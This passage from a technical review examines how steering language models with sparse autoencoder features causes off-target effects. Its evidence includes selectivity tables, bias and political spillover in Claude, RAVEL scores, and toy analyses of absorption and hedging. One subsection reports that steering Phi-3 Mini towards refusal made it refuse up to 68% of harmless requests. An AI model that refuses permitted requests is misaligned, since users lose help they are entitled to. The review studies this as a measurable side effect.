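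| | 0.9 | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Gemma-2-2B, SSAE | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| | 0.9 | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.21 (0.51) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that a small subset of the concepts can be steered cleanly, but they are generous in calling the best scores high. In seven of the 12 rows, even the most selective feature scores below 1, which means that its off-target effects add up to more than its intended effect. The clear exception is an SSAE feature on Pythia-70M that scores 2.74, where the intended effect is 73% of the total. That feature also raises the mean for its row considerably, from about 0.41 for the other ten features to 0.62.

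The study shows which concepts steered cleanly only in the colours of its heatmaps, but its text discusses one pair in more detail. In Gemma-2-2B, turning up the feature for positive sentiment often left the log-odds of science flat across a range of steering strengths. This happened less often in Pythia-70M, even though Gemma's features were less independent overall. Spillover between two given concepts therefore depends on the model.

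### Training on correlated concepts

The scores give little evidence that an SAE steers worse when it learns from text in which science and positive sentiment nearly always occur together. As the training correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ReLU scores hardly change, the mean Top-K scores go up a little, and the SSAE scores improve on Pythia-70M but get slightly worse on Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues also see no significant change in the heatmaps.

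However, the averages could easily hide this kind of damage. Only science and positive sentiment were correlated, so a merged feature would mainly affect two entries of the steering matrix, the effect of the science feature on positive sentiment and the reverse. Those are only two of the 88 off-target entries that determine the mean selectivity. The table also has no error bars. For the correlational metrics, Mueller and colleagues trained each SAE three times and reported the spread, but they did not report it for steering, so readers can't tell whether a rise from 0.33 to 0.62 is due to chance.

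A few generated samples suggest that a perfect correlation does some damage. With an SAE trained on uncorrelated sentences, steering Pythia-70M towards positive sentiment made it write about "the most important part of the process". With an SAE trained at a correlation of 1, the same steering made it write about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system. This is closer to science than to praise, which is what we would expect if the SAE had merged the two concepts. Mueller and colleagues report that outputs from such SAEs tend to change in several concepts at once, but they do not count how often this happens.

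They also repeated the experiments with a correlation between the past tense and the passive voice. Steering again had clear intended effects and many off-target ones. But in the first version of the study, the Top-K SAEs were far more likely to suppress unrelated concepts than without the correlation. Suppression makes sense between values that exclude each other, such as news and fantasy, but the grammar allows any tense with any domain. This difference appears only in the heatmaps.

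### Steering two features at once

Single features had many side effects, but pairs of features were almost perfectly disjoint, meaning that their effects added up when both were steered. When Mueller and colleagues steered a feature for the target concept together with one for an unrelated concept, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was just as close for features from SAEs trained on concepts with a correlation of 0.9, where Mueller and colleagues had expected more interaction.

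In the first version, the ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B was a partial exception when the target was science. Its $R^2$ was 0.93 to 0.94, and the plots showed a small gap between the predicted and actual effects. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that disjointness is a real finding about the features, since an SAE can fail the test.

This argument doesn't work for the SSAEs. They steer the last layer, which is also the layer the probes read, so no part of the model lies between the steering and the measurement. A probe only takes a weighted sum of the activation, so the effects of any two added vectors must add up. This guarantees the SSAEs' perfect 1.00 in every setting, which makes the score uninformative. The result is informative for the ReLU and Top-K SAEs because they steer the middle layer, and the later layers could have produced interactions.

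Even there, a high $R^2$ does not rule out interactions that matter to someone steering. The score compares the prediction errors with the overall spread of the effects, and much of that spread may come from the target's own feature. Suppose the joint effects on a concept are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and an interaction reduces the unrelated feature's contribution from the predicted 0.5 to 0.25. $R^2$ would still be above 0.99, although the predicted contribution was twice the actual one. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that interactions are small relative to the largest effects than that they are small relative to the side effects.

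### Could the probes be at fault?

Some of the spillover could come from probes that respond to more than one concept. To guard against this, Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe performed at chance level on the other concepts. They also trained the probes for the steering experiment only on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, so that one concept would not help predict another.

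The accuracy check can catch a probe that confuses two concepts, but it can miss a weaker leak. Suppose the tense probe outputs about +6 for the past and −6 for the present, and positive sentiment adds 0.5. The probe's yes-or-no answers still depend only on tense, so they predict sentiment no better than chance and the probe passes the check. But if steering makes the sentiment signal five times stronger than usual, it adds 2.5 to the probe's output without any change in tense. A stricter check would compare the tense probe's average output on positive and negative sentences. Such leaks could account for part of the measured spillover, but the published checks do not show how much.

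Generated text provides a second, very limited source of evidence. In one example, Gemma-2-2B continues "Once upon a time" with an anecdote about a box of pencils. With the science feature turned up, it writes about a girl with a congenital heart disease. The domain has clearly moved towards science, and the sentiment has arguably become more negative, but a single continuation isn't enough to distinguish the effect of steering from chance. That would require labeling many continuations for all four concepts, with and without steering.

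### Could they have picked the wrong features?

Arad and colleagues distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that help produce it in the output. They argue that earlier steering studies got weak results partly because they picked the wrong features. If so, the low scores might be due to the selection method, and the same SAE might contain better features.

This is where the influence-based selection is useful. For each feature, Mueller and colleagues multiply its activation $f_i$ by the slope of the probe's output $\Pi$ with respect to that activation:

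$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \cdot \frac{\partial \Pi}{\partial f_i}$$

A feature's attribution estimates how much the probe's output would fall if the feature were switched off. The feature with the highest average attribution seems to contribute most to the concept at the last layer, even if another feature correlates better with the concept in the text.

In the published version, Mueller and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with features chosen this way. These features had larger effects than the ones picked by correlation, but were slightly less selective. The effects of steering two features together were still almost perfectly additive.

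The ReLU SAE for Pythia-70M has almost the same mean selectivity with either selection method, at 0.29 and 0.30. The Top-K SAE has 0.84 in the published version and between 0.27 and 0.30 in the first. Other details may have changed between the versions, so the selection method may not be the whole cause. But the best published result clearly depends on choices that a user of SAEs would also have to make, and the more obvious way to find a strong feature could lose most of the selectivity.

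The rerun may also have missed better features. Attribution measures a feature's influence at its normal strength, but steering pushes the feature to five times its maximum, where further increases may have a quite different effect. Attribution also favors features with a large effect on the target concept and doesn't penalize effects on other concepts. The scores come from two reasonable ways of choosing features, but neither was designed to find the most selective feature in the dictionary, so the scores don't set a limit on what an SAE can do.

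### Comparisons that are missing

The study reports selectivity and independence scores only for the ReLU, Top-K and shift autoencoders. It reports none for random directions, or for the probes, untrained SAE and SAEs trained on ordinary text that it includes in its correlational tests.

Steering with a random direction would show how much of the spillover comes from the size of the change to the activation. Any sufficiently large change is likely to move some probes, even if it has nothing to do with the concepts they detect. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a later test of whether AI agents can do research with SAEs, includes such a control. It compares the text that a model writes without steering, with a feature's decoder direction added, and with a random direction of the same length added. If random directions moved the off-target concepts in Mueller and colleagues' matrix as far as the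 features did, the spillover would come from the steering strength more than from the features.

Steering along the probes' own directions would have helped show whether the SAEs cause the spillover. The probes' accuracy shows that the models keep the four concepts separate enough for a classifier to read, but not that the concepts can be changed separately. If steering with the probes had been much more selective than steering with the SAEs, the SAEs would be the cause of the spillover. If it had been just as unselective, the cause would more likely be how the model itself handles these concepts.

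Some off-target effects may come from the model rather than the SAE. Domain and voice are unrelated in the grammar, but Pythia and Gemma learned from ordinary text, where scientific writing uses the passive voice more than most writing does. A model that has learned this association may make the passive more likely whenever it is steered towards science. Even a perfect science feature would then produce what the steering matrix counts as an off-target effect. The study cannot separate such associations from flaws in the SAE.

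### How far the results extend

The comparison between kinds of SAE confounds training method with layer. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer, following the theory behind them, and the other SAEs on the middle layer. The SSAE's high score on Pythia-70M may therefore be partly due to the layer as well as the training method. They acknowledge the problem but report that the other SAEs tended to do worse on the last layer in pilot experiments, so moving them there would not have been fairer.

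Both models are also small by current standards. Pythia-70M often repeats itself even without steering. Given the prompt "It has been found that", it repeats "the one who is" until the sample ends. In a model that writes this badly, a shift in the probes' readings may have little to do with recognisable changes in the text. Gemma-2-2B writes coherently, and its mean scores in the first version were mostly lower than Pythia's, so the spillover isn't only due to using a very weak model. But two models are too few to show how spillover changes with model size.

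Each of the four concepts has a handful of distinct values. Mueller and colleagues did not test concepts that vary by degree, such as formality, or the more complex behaviours that people often want to steer, such as refusing a request. They present the study as a controlled test of when and why steering fails, and leave it to larger benchmarks to measure how often it fails in practice.

Template sentences may also shape the features. In this grammar, a phrase such as "the evil sorcerer" expresses both a domain and a sentiment, and an SAE trained on many repetitions of it could learn a feature for the whole phrase. Turning up that feature would move both concepts, but this would have little to do with how SAEs treat richer text, where evil and sorcerers often appear separately. The high disentanglement scores suggest that most features don't combine concepts this way, but the steering experiment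 uses only 11 features per SAE, so even a few that do could affect the averages.

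## Do features learned from ordinary text also have off-target effects?

Mueller and colleagues trained their SAEs on template sentences and judged the effects of steering mostly with probes. Other researchers have steered with SAEs that learned from far more varied text, and have measured things a user would notice, such as answers to test questions. They found off-target effects too, of three kinds:

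- **An effect on a related concept.** For example, a feature for opposing abortion might also increase opposition to immigration. The model itself may link the two views, as it may link science with the passive voice.
- **An effect on an unrelated concept.** For example, a science feature might change the tense. This is the clearest evidence that a feature is not selective.
- **A loss of general fluency or ability.** For example, the model might write garbled sentences or get its arithmetic wrong. A large enough push in almost any direction could cause this.

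### Features for social bias in Claude

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose 29 features, most with labels related to prejudice or politics, and added each feature's direction to the activations with steering coefficients between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedicine. They measured nine forms of social bias with BBQ, and also asked the model for opinions on abortion and immigration.

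For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU was highest with coefficients between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) includes an example of the damage, in which the model was asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it produced six varied endings. With a feature for awareness of gender bias set to 5, it produced one ending, followed by an explanation that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, the output was about elementary school teachers instead of the nurse and ended with "in't we?"

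The same range of steering strengths suited 29 different features, so the loss of ability probably depends more on steering strength than on the feature. The study did not steer along random directions as a control to confirm this.

Inside the usable range, the off-target effects were on other biases and opinions. Raising the coefficient of the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The researchers drew 10 answers per question, which makes the scores noisy, so the difference between 10% and 13% may mean little. Still, the side effect was about as large as the intended one. Gender bias and age bias are both forms of prejudice, so this is probably best counted as an effect on a related concept.

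The political results are similar. Over the same range, a feature for opposing abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, whereas the feature labeled as being about immigration increased it by only 4. The 4-point result may be partly due to an overly broad label. According to the appendix, that feature fires on a much narrower idea, that of foreigners taking jobs from native workers.

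Some of this spillover probably comes from the model and not from the SAE, because instructions in the prompt had cross-topic effects as well. When the researchers told the model to oppose abortion in general terms, it chose 51% anti-immigration answers. When they told it to support abortion rights in general terms, it chose 16%. (A stronger instruction to support abortion rights gave 41%, so the link isn't a simple one.)

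Some of the broad effects were welcome. A feature for "multiple perspectives" tended to lower all nine bias scores without reducing accuracy on BBQ. At a coefficient of 5, it lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%. These may or may not count as off-target effects, depending on how one reads the label, since a feature for balance arguably should reduce every kind of bias.

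### Refusal and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. To find a suitable feature, they had the model refuse to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and listed the features that fired on at least two tokens of the refusal, which numbered fewer than 100. They set the activations of candidates to 12 and tested them on 250 requests from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. For the main experiments, they used the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals.

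| | No steering | Feature set to 10 | Feature set to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Refusing harmless requests is a not very surprising effect on a closely related concept, but the lower test scores are a loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's test answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The model had become much more likely to choose option C on MMLU, whatever the question. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores 36% has lost most of what it could do. The SAE's reconstruction error isn't the cause either, because O'Brien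 and colleagues added it back.

To check whether refusal was a special case, they also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This lowered the test scores too, in some cases by more than the refusal feature did. The model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, steering towards refusal lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

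Unlike Anthropic, O'Brien and colleagues found no steering strength that was useful and did almost no harm to performance. Outputs began to change noticeably only above a value of about 10, and by then MMLU accuracy had already fallen by 10 points. The two studies' strength scales are not comparable, since one study added a fixed push and the other set the feature's value.

### Is the loss of ability unavoidable?

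More recently, *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found the same loss in a much larger model. The paper tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that takes a user's description of a behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish examples of it from counterexamples, and sets several of them at once. The researchers asked for 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while the model answered 171 MMLU questions.

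Accuracy dropped from 64% to 46% on Llama 8B and from 86% to 73% on Llama 70B. Coherence, which another language model rated out of 5, fell from 4.6 to 2.2 on the smaller model and from 4.9 to 3.9 on the larger one. Accuracy also varied a lot with the behaviour. On Llama 8B, it was 61% when steering towards concise answers but 32% when steering towards humour.

Asking for the behaviour in the prompt did not lower accuracy, so the steering must have caused the drop, not the behaviour itself. But part of the drop may reflect lost fluency more than lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark it in the required format. They also used the steering strengths the tool chose, so weaker steering might have lowered accuracy less.

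Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by choosing both features and strengths carefully. They searched Gemma-2-9B for features whose firing matched topic tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They scored each match with a version of F1, which is high only if the feature fires on most posts with the tag and few others. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best remaining matches, and tuned each feature's strength separately.

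They evaluated the steered text with AxBench, in which a language model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a reply with 0 points on any of them gets 0. The features scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not close to prompting. A feature that ruined the model's fluency could not have scored this well, so at least some features can add a topic without severely degrading the replies overall. But AxBench does not check for other concepts, so a baseball feature that also made every reply more cheerful would not get a lower rating for it.

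### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fills part of this gap by measuring side effects on specific facts. It tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes.

In the version that *SAEBench* uses, the SAE encodes the activations for two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo. A learned mask selects which features to copy. The experimenter replaces those features' values for Paris with their values for Tokyo, decodes the result and lets the model continue various prompts. If the edit targets the country, the model should continue "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but it should still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

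The cause score is how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is their average:

$$\text{disentanglement} = \frac{\text{cause} + \text{isolation}}{2}$$

An edit that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so it still scores 0.5 overall. Copying the whole activation from Tokyo changes everything, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes RAVEL, reports that this fails completely. A useful edit should therefore score well above 0.5.

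The first results for SAEs were barely better than doing nothing. On cities in Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues measured a cause score of 0.24 (how often an edit changed the intended attribute) and an isolation score of 0.82 (how often it left other attributes unchanged), for an average of 0.53. Results varied widely by attribute. Edits to a city's language almost never worked (cause 0.05) and rarely changed other attributes (isolation 0.92). Edits to its country usually worked (cause 0.70) but often changed other attributes as well (isolation 0.40).

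Newer scores are higher, partly because researchers now choose the features differently. Huang and colleagues chose them with a linear probe. *SAEBench* instead trains the mask that selects them on 7,000 examples to raise cause and isolation together, a method from Chaudhary and Geiger's *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024). Chanin's audit used this method on an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and got a score of 0.71. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.72 for SAEs on the same model, averaging a cause score of 0.70 and an isolation score of 0.74. At those scores, roughly three in ten attempts to change an attribute still fail, and about a quarter of the checks on other attributes find an unwanted change.

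The model itself allows cleaner edits than SAEs achieve. A supervised method in *SAEBench* that learns its own directions for each attribute scores 0.87. Among SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at different levels of one dictionary, scored best, and ReLU SAEs scored worst. Reducing feature splitting doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap with the supervised method. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced splitting, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same.

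### What a RAVEL score says about steering

RAVEL is good evidence that off-target effects on related concepts also occur at ordinary strengths. It gives features values that they take for another city, so the side effects can't be due to pushing them to five times their maximum.

Some of the off-target effects that RAVEL measures may be sensible inferences by the model's later layers, because the attributes are related. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia, but RAVEL counts that second change as a failure if the edit was supposed to change only the country.

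RAVEL also provides little evidence about single features, because the mask can select thousands. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) ran the selection for the country attribute on three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. It picked 2,828 features from a Top-K SAE, 3,654 from a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 from a ReLU SAE, and the effects of individual features usually spanned several directions. Only a small part of such a set is active for any one city, but intervening on the set is still very different from turning up one feature to change one concept.

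With so many features to choose from, even random ones do fairly well on RAVEL. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the decoder directions of some SAEs at random values and trained only the encoder. These SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal SAEs of the same type. Another version, whose directions could change as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, scored 0.78.

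Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good RAVEL score does not show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The fully random directions are better evidence for this than the adjustable ones, because training can still change an adjustable direction a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point.

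### Removing a concept from cleaner features

If off-target effects come from features that respond to several concepts, editing features that separate concepts better should cause fewer off-target effects. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026) on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, using five datasets of words or texts labeled by class.

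For each feature, they compared the distributions of its activations across the classes and gave it a separability score, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They then averaged the scores over all features and did the same for the entries of the raw activation vector.

They then tried to remove one class at a time. Their method estimates, from a feature's current activation $x$, the probability $\pi(x)$ that the input belongs to the target class, and shrinks the activation accordingly:

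$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \pi(x))\,x$$

An activation typical only of sports articles drops to almost zero, while one equally common in four classes loses only a quarter of its value. Activations far from the usual range for the target class don't change. The selective drop is the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes. The table compares Gemma's raw activations with an SAE that has about 65,000 features, of which 93 are active on average. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so a smaller rise means less general damage.

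| Dataset | Separability: raw, SAE | Selective drop: raw, SAE | Rise in perplexity: raw, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34, 0.60 | 0.22, 0.30 | 0.57, 0.34 |
| News topics | 0.37, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.60 | 0.39, 0.23 |
| Emotions | 0.32, 0.45 | 0.05, 0.23 | 0.15, 0.08 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.11, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.11 |
| Named entities | 0.31, 0.62 | 0.08, 0.51 | 0.20, 0.16 |

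Removal was more selective with the SAE on all five datasets and usually did less general damage. Across both models, the correlation between separability and the selective drop was 0.77 for methods that shrink activations gradually. The type of intervention also mattered, as setting the relevant features of this SAE to zero raised perplexity by 1.7 to 5.5, many times more than the gradual method did.

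This is the best result for SAEs among these studies, but the separability score probably makes them look better than they are. A feature gets a perfect score of 1 if all its activations fall in one class, and many of the 65,000 features may fire so rarely that this happens by chance. A feature that fires on only one text always scores 1. Part of the correlation may also come from the overall gap between SAEs and raw activations, since the calculation pools the two.

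The experiment also differs from ordinary steering because it weakens a concept by adjusting features throughout the dictionary, rather than strengthening a single feature. It has side effects on related concepts (business news when the target is sports) and general fluency, but it doesn't test whether removing sports also changes sentiment.

### Concepts with no connection to the target

Outside the template sentences, effects on unrelated concepts have received the least attention. *SAE++* (2026) reports one of the few direct checks, and found hardly any effect in language models that can also process images. It steered image captions towards or away from visual concepts, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether each of 20 unrelated concepts was present with and without steering. Steering with three kinds of SAE changed the judgement in 0.3% to 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for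 a random baseline.

*SAE++* cautions that the unrelated concepts were already rare in the captions before steering. Steering can't remove a concept that isn't there, so the check could mostly detect only concepts that newly appeared. Rarity also makes a real shift hard to see, because a concept found in 0.1% of captions would still appear in only 0.7% if its log-odds rose by 2. The low rates in *SAE++* are therefore compatible with off-target shifts as large as those in the template experiments, although they suggest that a user would seldom notice such shifts in a caption.

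## Do the features themselves mix or split concepts?

If SAE features are themselves impure, that would explain off-target effects. An SAE's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, but has no term for whether those features match the concepts that the language model uses. If another dictionary gives a lower loss than the model's own concepts would, training moves towards that dictionary. A decoder direction may then combine two concepts or capture only part of one. Researchers mostly study this in toy cases, where they construct the activations and so know which concepts are present.

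### One concept, many features

Feature splitting is the mildest of these problems. For example, a dictionary may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the general category is what the language model uses (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*).

Splitting a feature into narrower ones can lower the loss even when there are no finer distinctions to find, so the narrower features may or may not reflect distinctions that the model makes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a toy case in which the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so a perfect dictionary needs only two features. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two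 at every penalty weight tested up to about 7.

Splitting also occurs in real models. In GPT-2-small, a binary property of a sentence's word order was spread over at least ten features. Each fired on a small group of prompts with no obvious theme.

### Gaps in general features

A general feature can also remain in the dictionary but stop firing wherever a more specific feature fires instead. This is called absorption. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a dictionary has one feature for female names and another for the name "Lily". Training pushes the general feature to fire on every female name except Lily.

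Shi and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Let $w_1$ be the direction for female names and $w_2$ a perpendicular direction for Lily, both of length 1. The activation for "Lily" is then $w_1 + w_2$. If each feature matches one concept, both fire on "Lily", each with a value of 1. But the SAE can tilt the general feature's encoder away from Lily and change the specific feature's decoder direction to make up for it:

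$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \qquad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

Here $u_1$ is the general feature's encoder direction, and $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the activations on "Lily" add up to $2 - \delta$, so the sparsity penalty falls as absorption grows. Suppose 20% of tokens are other female names and 10% are "Lily". Full absorption then lowers the average penalty from 0.4 to 0.3. Many SAEs force all decoder directions to have length 1, in which case the penalty falls only to 0.34.

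The general feature is now a worse detector, but its decoder direction is still exactly $w_1$, so it steers as cleanly as before. The specific feature fires only on "Lily", but steering with it pushes just as hard towards female names in general. This is hardly a fault, since Lily is a female name, but it means that steering with either feature now moves the general concept.

Shi and colleagues also describe a case in Gemma-2-2B where a feature for words that begin with S matched a probe for that letter fairly well but never fired on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model's preference for the correct first letter over the others fell by more than 6 logits, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the feature. The feature's decoder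 direction therefore encoded the word's first letter as well as the word itself.

Nobody knows how common absorption is. Average rates reached about 0.35 in a test of many SAEs, but the test covered only first letters and used hand-set thresholds.

### Blending correlated concepts

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both concepts. When there is room for only one, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing some of the other concept into the same direction. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

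Suppose the direction for animals is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for dogs is $(0, 1)$. An animal is present in 25% of activations, and a fifth of those animals are dogs. So 20% of activations are $(1, 0)$, 5% are $(1, 1)$, and the rest are zero. The SAE has a single feature with the direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and it reconstructs each activation by projecting it onto that direction. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ for other animals and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ for dogs, so the expected error is

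$$L(\theta) = 0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

With $\theta = 0$, the feature represents animals and nothing else, and the error is 0.050, all of it from dogs. A slight tilt towards dogs reduces that error straight away and costs almost nothing on other animals, because $\sin^2\theta$ is tiny for small angles. The minimum is where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.20} = 0.5$$

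which gives a tilt of about 13 degrees, an error of 0.038 and the direction $(0.97, 0.23)$. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE with these probabilities, the feature's overlap with the second concept was about a quarter of its overlap with the first, close to the 0.24 calculated here.

Steering with this feature by adding 5 times its direction moves the activation 4.9 towards animals and 1.2 towards dogs. Someone who wants a story about animals will get extra dogs, but no extra cats. Steering more gently doesn't help, because both effects shrink in proportion. The problem gets worse if the concepts occur together more often. If 10% of activations contain another animal and 30% contain a dog, the best tilt is about 40 degrees, and steering moves the activation 85% as far towards dogs as towards animals.

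A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because dogs never appear without an animal, so the tilt never makes the feature fire more often. Chanin and colleagues also tried concepts that are not nested in this way:

- When the second concept was merely more likely in the presence of the first, the feature blended them under a light sparsity penalty but not under a heavy one.
- When it was less likely in the presence of the first, the feature contained a negative amount of it, whatever the penalty.
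- When the two were independent, the feature was clean. The decoder's constant term, $b_{\text{dec}}$, took up the average of the second concept instead.

Giving the SAE two features solved the problem for the correlated and anti-correlated pairs. A real SAE can't be fixed so easily, because even very large dictionaries seem to have fewer features than the model has concepts.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should lose that part. The old directions did shift this way, more than they would have along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the shift was largest for dictionaries of about 4,000 features or fewer and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. One new feature fired on style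 sheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most was for an HTML attribute used mainly to link to them. Chanin and colleagues did not steer with any of these features, so the size of the resulting off-target effects is unknown.

### Too few active features

Even a dictionary with a feature for every concept can blend concepts if too few features are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy case with five concepts, two of which were present on average. The first concept was correlated with the other four. An SAE that allowed two active features on average learned all five concepts correctly. When the SAE allowed only 1.8 on average, the features for the other four concepts each included some of the first. The amount increased with the strength of the correlation, was zero when there was no correlation, and was negative when the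 correlation was negative.

This blending lowers the loss. In a larger toy case with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average, but the SAE could use only five features at a time. The squared error was 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions and 2.73 for a trained SAE with blended ones. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary.

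Allowing too many active features also causes blending, but many features stay correct, whereas allowing too few makes all of them wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right number for the middle of Gemma-2-2B is about 200 to 250. They base this on how much decoder directions overlap and how well a few features can classify text, so their evidence is about detection. They find that most publicly available SAEs use fewer than 100 active features. The SAE that O'Brien and colleagues used for refusal allowed 32, though in a different model.

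Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that blended features explain some of the disappointing results of steering. Steering with a blended feature pushes the model towards several concepts at once, possibly in combinations that did not occur in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Negative components may be even worse. A feature for French poetry might include a negative Harry Potter component, and the opposite of a concept's direction may not mean anything to the model. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by steering.

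### Composite features

An SAE can also blend concepts that are independent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one to represent the blue square.

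The larger SAE reconstructs the activations just as well and has a lower sparsity penalty. If all decoder directions have length 1, the six-feature dictionary represents a blue square with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. The composite feature points halfway between blue and square, and needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The penalty is lower even if colour and shape are uncorrelated.

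Steering with the "blue square" feature moves blue and square equally, so its selectivity for blue is 1 if square is the only other concept on the list. The dictionary has no purer feature for blue. We could also describe blue as split across three features, each mixed with a shape.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs recovered the model's own concepts, a larger SAE should contain the features of a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one had missed. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, most of them trained on GPT-2-small. Some features from a larger SAE improved the smaller one's reconstructions because they added information it had missed. Others made the reconstructions worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in another form. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, as a "blue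 square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether those directions were themselves sums of simpler ones. The second SAE had 2,304 features and explained about 55% of the variance in the first's 49,152 decoder directions, using about four features for each. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Adding the Einstein direction would therefore also add some of the "Germany" direction. Whether that is a side effect or part of the concept of Einstein depends on what the person steering wants.

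The evidence for composite features is incomplete. Shi and colleagues point out that the second SAE only describes the first one's decoder directions, not how the language model uses them. The model might process Einstein as a single unit even if the Einstein direction is close to a sum of others. The second SAE also leaves almost half of the variance unexplained.

It seems clear that no dictionary size avoids every problem, because hedging is worse in small dictionaries and absorption is worse in large ones. In *SAEBench*, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction for every type of SAE but increased absorption for every type except Matryoshka SAEs. Martin-Linares and Ling note that features can also change when researchers merely repeat the training. So a finding that a concept has no selective feature applies only to the SAE tested, and a different SAE for the same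 layer might have one.

### Does blending explain the spillover?

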